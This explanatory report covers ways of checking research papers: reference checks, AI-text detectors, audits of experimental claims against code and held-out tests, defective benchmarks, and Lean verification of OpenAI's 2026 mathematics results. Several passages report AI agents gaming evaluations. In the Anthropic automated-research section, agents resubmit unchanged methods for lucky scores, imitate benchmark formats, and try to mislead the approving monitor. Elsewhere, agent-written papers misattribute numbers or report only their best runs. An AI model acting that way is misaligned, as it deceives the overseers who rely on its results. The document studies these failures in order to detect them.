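A reference check takes less work than any other test of a paper's content. A program looks up each cited work's title, authors and identifier in a bibliographic database, and a person then searches for any works the program can't find. The manual search is needed because databases have gaps and authors misspell titles, so the program will usually miss some real works.

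Once a person has confirmed that a cited work doesn't exist, the evidence against the submission is nearly decisive. Honest authors get page numbers and years wrong, but they very rarely cite a plausible but nonexistent paper and attribute it to real people. Such a reference shows that the authors never read something they cite as support, so a referee has little reason to trust the parts of the paper that are harder to check. It doesn't prove that the paper's main result is false.

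Passing the reference check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because most flawed papers have real references. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 hypothetical submissions are flawed, and that 20 of the flawed papers and one of the 600 sound papers contain an invented reference. Of the 21 papers that fail the check, 20 (95%) are flawed. Of the 979 that pass, 380 (38.8%) are flawed, compared with 40% of all submissions, so an editor learns almost nothing from a clean reference list. Nearly all the repetitive health papers in the previous section would pass.

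Searching for cited references to confirm that they exist will probably catch less over time, because an author or a model with web access can run the same search before submission. The references would then at least exist, which is some improvement, but the check would catch only the most careless authors.

ETV Bharat mentions recent studies that found more fabricated citations in biomedical research. These counts are easy to misread because some give the share of references that are fabricated and others give the share of papers with at least one. If one reference in 1,000 is fabricated, each paper has 50 references and the fabrications are spread at random, about 5% of papers contain at least one. The share of papers is much lower if the fabrications are concentrated in a few papers whose authors pasted in whole lists. Counts based only on database lookups will also treat some real works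 as fabricated because the database lacks them.

### What a text detector adds

A detector estimates whether AI wrote a text, and an editor who uses one to screen papers assumes that this predicts their quality. The best evidence on this assumption comes from *Organization Science*, a management journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), an editorial by the journal's AI task force, analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, including rejected papers that a study of published articles would leave out.

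They used Pangram, a commercial detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). They scored abstracts, then checked 230 full manuscripts and found that papers with high-scoring abstracts usually had a lot of AI writing throughout. Individual papers varied widely, and some with a low-scoring abstract had a high-scoring body. The detector classed nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT, the baseline period, as human.

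Submissions rose by 42% between the period from January 2022 to November 2023 and the same months two years later. The number with little or no AI writing fell, and papers with more AI writing made up the difference. Some of those papers would have existed anyway, written by hand, so the growth in AI-written papers is larger than the growth AI caused. The fates of papers submitted after ChatGPT's release differed by score:

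| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Sent to review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 56.3% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 61.1% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 43.2% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 30.4% | 3.2% |

The editors probably didn't know which papers a model had written, but they immediately rejected 70% of the highest-scoring group, compared with 44% of the lowest. Papers with light AI use did slightly better than papers with almost none, though the difference could easily be chance.

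The last column exaggerates the gap. Of the 144 papers in the highest group that went to review, 83 were rejected and 15 received invitations to revise. The other 46 had neither outcome, most likely because they were recent and still under review. Among papers with a decision, reviewers and editors invited revisions for 15% of the highest group and 23% of the lowest. The editors' first screen had evidently removed much of the difference.

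The table can also be used to estimate the effect of an automatic rule. Rejecting every paper with a score above 70% would have removed 473 of 4,715 submissions (10%), including 144 of the 2,475 that editors sent to referees. It would also have removed at least 15 of the 485 papers that the journal wanted to see again. A threshold of 30% would have removed 25% of submissions and 18% of those sent to referees, but also at least 55 (11%) of the papers that the journal wanted to see again. Neither rule comes close to replacing an editor's judgement.

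It is also doubtful that the AI writing itself made papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author with more and less AI writing, the detector's score no longer had a significant effect on the decision. This suggests that a high score partly reflects who is submitting. The editorial also finds that AI-written papers increased more at business schools that had responded most strongly to a list of counted journals. Authors there have more reason to submit a weak paper on the chance that it gets in. A detector doesn't remove that incentive, although it may change how they disguise the text.

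### Provenance or defects

Screening by provenance has some advantages. A detector requires no knowledge of the subject, and it works on fluent papers with real references, where a defect check usually finds nothing. A rule about authorship also suits a journal that could receive 20 papers from one person using a model. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*, a university summary of the *Organization Science* findings, reports that manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal, so the pattern does not just reflect one journal's editorial preferences.

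Accuracy is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent evaluation from 2025 in which Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000 and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of texts from four models. Binoculars did far worse on the full papers in SciSlopBench. But if arXiv received 20,000 human-written submissions in a month, an error rate of one in 1,000 would still produce 20 false accusations. The 2025 evaluation also tested models that are now old, though Pangram has since updated its detector. An error rate that is low on average can still be higher for a particular group of authors.

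People writing in a second language have the most to lose from screening by AI score. They have a good reason to use a model for their English, and at *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English is not the native language were among the most likely to do so. Editors were already 32 percentage points more likely to reject these teams' papers without review, with AI score, readability, and time of submission held constant. Topic or methods may explain part of that gap. When Gartenberg and colleagues accounted for authors' location, the association between AI score and rejection shrank by about 30%. A rule based on the score would therefore have reproduced some of the gap automatically, and rejected authors could not have contested the decision by showing that their research was sound.

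AI writing did not help these authors get past the first screen either. A one-standard-deviation increase in readability lowered the chance of rejection by only two or three percentage points, and the abstracts with more AI writing were harder to read. They had less passive voice and hedging but more jargon and long words.

Screening by defect holds every author to the same standard. The editor can point to an invented reference or a table that doesn't match the abstract, and the author can dispute it. Nobody has to guess how the paper was produced. Detectors can't settle that question because they analyze only the writing, and a model may have written the code and chosen the analysis for a paper whose prose is entirely human. However, simple defect checks, such as looking for invented references, catch careless papers but let through those that are merely pointless.

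Disclosure rules can show how a paper was produced without the use of a detector. arXiv allows AI in research if authors report significant use, and it holds every author responsible for the whole paper whatever tools produced it. A disclosure takes almost no time to read and can help a referee decide what to check, such as a proof that a model drafted. But careless authors are the least likely to provide one. If journals also treated papers that disclose AI use more harshly, careful authors would have a reason not to disclose it either. Gartenberg and colleagues add that disclosure doesn't reduce the number of papers.

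Defects therefore seem better grounds than detector scores for rejecting or punishing anyone, and arXiv bases its bans on them. A high score is more useful as a reason to look at a submission sooner or more closely, since the editor still has to find something wrong before rejecting it. This takes more time than automatic rejection, but it keeps the 15 papers that *Organization Science* would have lost that way.

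### Why the cheap checks come first

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 submissions are flawed and that a screen removes half of the flawed papers and 2% of the sound ones. The screen removes 200 flawed papers and 12 sound ones, so experts read 788 papers instead of 1,000. The share of flawed papers in their reading falls from 40% to about 25%.

If an expert spends four hours on a paper and the screen takes five minutes, screening all 1,000 papers takes 83 hours and saves the experts 848. Running the screen after expert review would save almost no time, because the experts would already have spent 4,000 hours. The same papers would pass both checks in either order, provided neither verdict influenced the other. In this example, the screen saves time overall as long as it takes less than about 51 minutes per paper, which is 21.2% of four hours.

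The screen also rejects 12 sound papers. An expert who wrongly rejects a paper has at least read it, but a paper removed by a screen may never reach a reader who could notice the mistake. Authors therefore need a way to appeal, and experts should occasionally read a random sample of the rejected papers, which would also test whether the 2% figure is accurate.

Screening becomes more valuable as submissions grow. If experts have H hours in total and N papers to read, each paper gets H/N hours. With k times as many papers and the same experts, each gets

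**H / (kN) = (1/k) × (H/N)**

or 1/k of the attention it had before. At *Organization Science*, where k is 1.42, that would be 70%. At arXiv, where September's submissions almost doubled in two years, it would be about half if the moderators' total time had stayed the same.

If submissions grow k-fold and total expert time stays fixed, a screen has to remove 1 − 1/k of the papers for each remaining one to get as much time as before. That is half of them after a doubling and 90% after a tenfold increase. The screen in the example removes only 21%, so if submissions doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 with the same mix of papers, each one that reached an expert would get 63% of the original time. If all 1,000 extra papers were flawed, the screen would remove 712 of the 2,000, and each remaining paper would get 78% of the original time.

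Screening can also overwhelm moderators if a person has to check every submission. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told RMF24 that he can no longer go through each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the most valuable ones.

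## Checking experimental results against code, data and held-out tests

An empirical paper that passes the first screen may still report numbers that its experiments never produced, and a referee who has only the text can rarely tell. When Luo and colleagues gave a fault detector the code and logs as well as the text, its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80% for peeking at test data, but only from 53.5% to 70% for selective reporting of experiments. It still flagged 22% and 27% of the sound work in these two tests, so a person has to check what it flags.

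Without those files, a checker can only test whether the paper's numbers agree with each other. For example, ten people who answer a question with whole numbers can't have an average of 3.47, because their answers would have to add up to 34.7. The GRIM test, an older tool mentioned in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), catches impossible averages like this one. It misses an average that is mathematically possible but that an agent copied from the wrong experiment.

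### The five steps of an audit

If the authors supply their code, logs and data, a checker can go through the paper as follows:

1. List every number, method description and conclusion in the paper, with the evidence each one needs. This exposes conclusions that have no evidence behind them.
2. Trace each number to the log of the run that produced it. This exposes invented numbers and real numbers attached to the wrong experiment.
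3. Rerun the code with fresh seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. This exposes scores that don't reproduce or that depended on one lucky run.
4. Test the finished method on held-out data. This exposes overfitting, and gains that came from picking the best of many attempts.
5. Compare the code with the method section. This exposes false descriptions and programs that raise the score without solving the problem.

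*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the evidence they need, which is a useful way to organize the list. A citation needs a real source whose content fits the sentence, a number needs a recorded output, a method description needs matching code, and a conclusion needs other claims to support it. For example, "outperforms the baseline by 5%" rests on the baseline's score and the new method's, so the checker has to trace both.

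### Tracing numbers and rerunning code

Finding a number in an agent's files is not enough to show that it supports the claim in the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems. A language model had judged the integrity of all 135 submissions and passed only 21. The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run.

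Automatically searching an agent's files for the reported value rarely catches the most common fault, misattributed numbers. This check accepted 87% to 95% of them. The files can contain thousands of results, and an accuracy of 0.91 may well appear in several of them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also tests whether the words around a number in the paper identify the right result, and compares that match with the matches for nearby decoy values. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%). But it certified only 23% of the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A checker who treated every uncertified number as false would therefore reject more traceable claims than untraceable ones. A language model given the same evidence recovered more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed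 ones.

The benchmark's pass rate also depends on the judge. When the researchers had a different model regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed twice as many.

Meng and colleagues, a team at Google, audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five automated research systems. They reran each submitted program on the task's official scorer and accepted the paper's score if it matched the new result within a tolerance for noise. For the worst system, 42% of the scores passed. A language model also compared each paper's method section with its code several times, and a majority vote decided the result. A paper could simplify its description of the code, and failed only if it described a fundamentally different algorithm. Across the four systems that the team had not built, the share of papers whose method matched their code ranged from 20% to 80%.

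The fifth system, ScientistOne, is the auditors' own. It did best, with 12 of 12 scores verified and 14 of 15 methods matched. It checks each claim against its evidence while writing the paper, so its designers had in effect prepared it for an audit like this one. An outside audit would be better evidence of its reliability. The failures of the other four systems are harder to dismiss than ScientistOne's success.

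Some of the work of checking a paper against its code takes very little effort. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that confirms, among other things, that the functions named in a report exist in the source files and that the parameters and scores match. The audit found no substantive mismatch in the report it covered, but a function can have the right name and still compute the wrong thing. ReAgent, the auditing tool in *Beyond the Text* (2026), has a better chance of catching such an error because it runs the code as well as reading it.

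Reading the code can also expose reward hacking that a rerun would miss. If a program contains the answers to known test cases or exploits the way the scorer works, rerunning it will produce the same score. Into the Unknown, however, reports that its judge recorded almost no overt cheating and that most failures were mismatches between the write-up and the work.

### Selection noise

A paper can pass every check described so far and still report a gain that isn't real. In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarize, agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. The reported numbers were real and each had a log, but little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not allow.

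To see how large a gain selection alone can produce, take 20 variants of a method, none with any real effect, whose scores scatter around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1 point. For n such variants with standard deviation σ, the probability that the best one gains no more than x points is

**P(best ≤ x) = Φ(x/σ)ⁿ**

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below z standard deviations above its mean. With 20 variants, the best beats the baseline by more than 1 point 97% of the time, and its average gain is about 1.9 points. With 150 variants, the average gain is about 2.6 points.

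On a held-out test, the winning variant's average gain is zero, because the luck that put it first doesn't carry over. Rerunning it with new seeds on the original test removes only some of that luck, because a variant may also happen to suit that test's particular questions, and retraining doesn't remove that advantage.

If researchers run all 20 variants on the held-out data and report the best, however, the 1.9 points come back.

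### Automated alignment researchers

A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how held-out tests can help check research by agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to reduce ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves contrary to what people want. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that the best method achieved on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing and on a different test that the researchers held out.

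| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Improvement achieved | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% | False premises, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in a disguise | 67% | An unseen family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | 79% | Agents using tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | 41% | Unseen games from a benchmark the agents optimized |
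| Deception | Stating known falsehoods under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claiming what a source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | 60% | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal data wrongly | 57% | An unseen regulation, the GDPR |
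| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | Text-adventure choices between reward and ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | Science questions |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score from a separate evaluator. The paper was final before there were any results, so the agent couldn't adjust its reasoning to suit them. A monitoring model read the code and rejected the method if it differed materially from the description. The study carried out the fifth step of the audit before each experiment instead of after it.

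Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the improvement was

**closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)**

so a model that rose from 0.5 to 0.8 had closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't win by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring the hard one.

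The agents never learned which benchmark the researchers had held out, and file permissions kept them from reading its data. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out test. If the methods had no effect, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. The result is good evidence that the gains were not just selection noise or a fit to particular questions. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods that the agents optimized on only one did not generalize.

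Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger and in Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour over up to five turns. For these tests, they chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark, which made that benchmark part of the selection. Petri was not used for selection, and there the chosen methods beat the baseline for almost every failure and conversation length.

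The researchers deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the optimized ones, so success on them doesn't show that a method reduces other kinds of deception or bias. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they describe the benchmarks as only proxies for how a model misbehaves in real use.

The check for side effects was weak. It rejected a method only if the model's score on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following fell clearly outside the range of statistical error, which took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

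For a human baseline, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours to develop one. The team then implemented each idea and trained the model with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

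Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the agents saw their scores and tried again all day, while the human researchers could not. This matters a lot because the score is a geometric mean, so a good idea that doesn't improve one benchmark scores zero, and the human researchers couldn't then fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

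The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The benchmarks average about 200 questions each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, or 7 points as a share of the remaining gap. Averaging four such benchmarks halves this to about 3.5 points. If all 150 methods were equally good, noise would make the best one look about 9 points better than it was. By this rough estimate, noise can't explain an improvement of 82% on deception, but it could account for a good part of the 26% on sycophancy.

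Some agents exploited the noise on purpose. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that approved proposals. Some attempts involved more than one of these methods. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported result. These counts cover only the cases that the monitor caught, and the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to evade it.

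### Faults in the tests themselves

The procedure so far relies on the test being sound. Audits of three widely used benchmarks suggest that this is risky, even when experts have reviewed the test.

| Benchmark | Problems examined | Share defective | Direction of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 59.4% of the 138 | Rejects correct work |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 by an automatic filter, 286 of them in depth | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 | Mostly rejects correct work, sometimes passes incomplete work |
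| FrontierMath | All 350 | 42% | Probably rejects correct answers in most cases |

In the two SWE-bench sets, a model has to change a real program, and tests are then run on the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. One of OpenAI's models had often failed these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found about 82 (59.4%) defective. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so working solutions that used another name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that looked suspicious. The defective problems they found are about 16% of all 500, but the other 362 weren't reviewed.

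OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their published fixes, evidently from training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and a model that passes such a task may be relying on memorized details instead of skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, agents with a researcher making the final judgment found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who independently audited the whole set, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Most of the faults again cause correct work to be rejected, but the agents judged 4.1% of the tasks broken because their tests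 cover too little and can pass an incomplete fix. The engineers put that figure at 9.4%.

These audits probably undercount tests that pass bad work. Investigators who start from problems that models fail will mostly find tests that are too strict, since a test that accepts a wrong solution produces no failure to investigate. The pass rates are further evidence of undercounting. The best models reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. The agents counted about 170 broken tasks, even leaving out those with tests that cover too little, so 561 tasks remain. The models must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks with tests or instructions that should have made a correct solution fail. Some models may have guessed what the tests wanted, and others may have found the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the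 ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has an answer key instead of tests. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Expert review had evidently missed most of the errors the first time.

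When an answer key is wrong, correct answers are usually marked wrong. FrontierMath problems have large or complicated solutions that are hard to guess, so a wrong answer would seldom match a wrong key unless the model made the same mistake as the problem's author. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction while the rankings stayed much the same. This fits the explanation, but the source is a marketing agency's blog post and therefore weak evidence.

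When filtering research, a test that passes wrong work is more dangerous than one that rejects correct work, because authors will probably complain about a wrongful rejection but have no reason to object to a wrongful pass. A checker can look for both errors by running the test on a few solutions known to be correct, preferably written in different ways, and a few that deliberately leave out part of the task. This takes far less work than the OpenAI audits, in which five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks for SWE-bench Pro alone.

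### Worthwhile questions and meaningful measures

An audit doesn't assess whether a paper's question is worth asking. Most of the formulaic NHANES papers could pass nearly all of the audit's checks, and even an association that held up in a second population might teach a reader very little. Agents can likewise get all the engineering right and make little scientific progress.

The audit also doesn't check whether the paper's measure is a good one. In the Anthropic study, deception means stating something the model privately knows to be false. A model that learned to mislead people with carefully chosen true statements could do well on both the optimized and held-out benchmarks, and every number in the paper would still trace to its log. To notice the problem, someone has to ask what the benchmarks were supposed to measure, and the code and logs don't contain the answer.

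## Checking mathematical proofs

In mathematics, a program can check the reasoning itself. Someone first has to write the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof assistant then checks every step. This catches errors that a referee might miss in a long proof. But the program only confirms that the formal statement follows from the axioms, so a person still has to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians cared about.

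### What a proof assistant checks

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. Ordinary programming languages use types to stop a program from adding a number to a word. Lean's types can express much more, such as "n is even". An object of that type must contain a number k and evidence that n = 2k. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that each part of a proof has the type that the next part needs. If a step doesn't follow, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof.

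The tools that help people and models write proofs can be large and buggy without making the proofs unreliable, because Lean's kernel still checks whatever they produce. Someone can leave a step unproved by writing "sorry" in its place, or add an axiom that assumes the hard part, but Lean can list both.

When a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the statement, exactly as written, follows from the axioms and definitions. Suppose someone formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The proof then takes one line, because any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1. The kernel would accept this proof, although it would show nothing about Goldbach's conjecture.

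Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that people run together when they call a proof verified:

- Does the conclusion follow? The kernel answers this at almost no cost.
- Does the formal statement, with all its definitions, say what the conjecture says? Someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language has to compare them.
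- Does the result matter? Referees and the wider field judge whether it is new, fairly presented and interesting.

Kallel is a strategy consultant and El Louadi works at a management school in Tunis. They take no position on the mathematics, so their paper is more useful for its measurements and general argument than for judging any particular proof.

Their clearest example of a statement that says the wrong thing comes from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74.05%. One can state a version of it for a ball of radius r in two ways:

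**For every packing there is a c such that, for every r, density ≤ π/√18 + c/r**

**There is a c such that, for every packing and every r, density ≤ π/√18 + c/r**

In the lower version, the same constant c works for all packings. If c were 5, no packing could exceed 74.05% by more than half a percentage point in a ball of radius 1,000. In the upper version, c can differ between packings and might be 500 for another one, so no single limit applies to all packings at that radius. According to Kallel and El Louadi, N. Scharf pointed out in 2017 that Thomas Hales, who led the project, had proved the upper version instead of the intended lower one.

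The slip does limited harm, because c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so each packing's limiting density still can't exceed π/√18. But a kernel can't catch this kind of slip, since it will accept a valid proof of either version, and Flyspeck was an unusually careful project.

Formal checking may even make such slips easier to miss. Anyone who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so notices if the statement makes no sense. When a kernel checks each line instead, nobody has to read the proof that way.

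### May: a counterexample that five mathematicians rewrote

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians expected a maximum of n^(1+o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements that exceed this maximum by a polynomial factor, so the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

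The same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a shorter version of the argument that they had rewritten and verified themselves. They had presumably seen the original before the announcement. They also traced the argument's main ideas to earlier mathematicians, and Sawin later supplied an explicit constant. Gowers indicated that he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

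This is the most secure of the year's three big releases, and it is accepted because people have read and understood the argument. No one seems to have found an error. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers by other researchers that build on it, including one that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

### August: ten results with Lean proofs

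On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems in geometry, coding theory, group theory and computer science. By OpenAI's account, an internal version of its next model, Astra, found all ten arguments for about $2,000 in tokens. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized each argument in Lean. The company says it takes responsibility for their correctness.

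The Lean files have no unproved steps, and they use only the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library. OpenAI also supplied what a reader needs to recheck them with a second, independent kernel. It is therefore about as certain as anything in mathematics that the formal conclusions follow from those axioms.

Kallel and El Louadi measured the files to find out how much a person still had to read. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. OpenAI had put the statements in separate files to make them easier to check. The statement of the result on Connes's rigidity conjecture is 223 lines long, and a reader with the right expertise could get through it in an afternoon.

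However, the 12 statement files contain 218 new definitions for 38 theorems. Unlike definitions in the shared library, these have had no previous users who might have noticed a mistake. The file on spherical codes has 60 of them. The file on the closest vector problem, a lattice problem important in cryptography, has 40, including its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The file on non-sofic groups has only three.

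These measures are crude. The count treats easy and hard definitions alike and includes definitions that may have no equivalent in the library, but it still shows where an expert would spend time.

The files' metadata lists their review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that only a model checked whether the statements have the intended meaning. Kallel and El Louadi concede that someone at OpenAI may still have read them.

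Mathematicians' first complaints were about credit and novelty. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that the sphere-packing proof relies on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. He argues that OpenAI in effect plagiarized his work. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found that the key step in the non-sofic result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians tried to credit these papers properly in the manuscript, and he blames the company's publicity. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade, and it later corrected that wording.

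A proof checker can't detect any of this. Andreas Thom of Dresden, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still described the non-sofic result as "creative and at the same time elementary".

### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

Mathematicians can build from any group an object called its von Neumann algebra, which usually loses a lot of information about the group. Alain Connes conjectured that two groups with the same algebra must be the same group if both have a technical property called (T) and satisfy the infinite conjugacy class condition. This condition says that for every element x except the identity, the products gxg⁻¹ take infinitely many values as g runs through the group. OpenAI's model produced a claimed counterexample, an infinite family of different groups that satisfy both conditions and share an algebra.

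Within a day, a critique appeared whose author claimed to have traced the whole Lean file and found that the groups fail the infinite conjugacy class condition. An OpenAI mathematician publicly rebutted it, and other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The institution named in the critique seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. Some participants decided who was right by asking language models. When Kallel and El Louadi wrote, four weeks after the release, there was still no agreed answer.

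The critique has a weakness that the paper doesn't point out. The paper says that the formal statement includes the infinite conjugacy class condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already confirmed that the groups in the Lean file satisfy it. The paper also says that an auditor can't settle the dispute from the statement alone, because it concerns whether certain lemmas apply to the construction. But a kernel checks whether each lemma applies. Any groups that meet correct definitions are enough to prove that such groups exist.

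The result could still fail in two ways. The groups in the manuscript could differ from those in the Lean file, or one of the file's other definitions could be wrong. Kallel and El Louadi point to the definition of property (T), which requires checking a group's representations, the ways it can act on certain spaces. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and the file's definition covers only spaces in the same universe as the group. They don't call this a defect, but an expert has to decide whether the restriction matters.

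### What the human audit found

A more favourable picture comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. They examined 18 assessments that together cover all ten August results, and no confirmed mathematical error in a main result survives in them. Later papers, some of which used AI, support several of the results in different ways:

| Result | Assessments | What later work adds |
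|---|---|---|
| Non-sofic groups | 2 | Fournier-Facio, and Kun and Thom, reuse the method to produce new examples |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | Zhou gives a separate counterexample, a pair of groups instead of an infinite family |
| Closest vector problem | 2 | Song proves a stronger theorem, which implies OpenAI's if the definitions match |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Liu settles a related question, which doesn't confirm OpenAI's proof |

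If Zhou's counterexample holds, the Connes conjecture is false even if OpenAI's construction has a flaw. Zhou worked independently of OpenAI's project but had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

The main reservation in the audit concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several passages were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. If the Lean proof states the theorem correctly, the theorem is true even if the written argument has a gap.

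Reviewers can also be wrong. In an early audit of the result on quantum games, Sienicki and Sienicki thought they had found a confusion of winning with losing. The manuscript had a bar over a symbol, which changed "win" to "lose", but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. They withdrew the objection.

The audit shows that people did look at the August results, although Kallel and El Louadi give the impression that they didn't. But the audit is not fully independent, because Sienicki and Sienicki organized the reviews they summarize, wrote some of them, and used AI to help write the article. Three of the ten results have only one assessment. The 18 documents don't represent 18 separate reviewers, and in some of them the reviewer checked an argument's structure without rederiving its estimates.

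### October: 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the company published the results it considered sufficiently significant. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

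Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Lean proofs accompany about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics papers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative acknowledged publishing about half of the results without full verification. For those results, readers had only the model's prose and whatever checks OpenAI had run.

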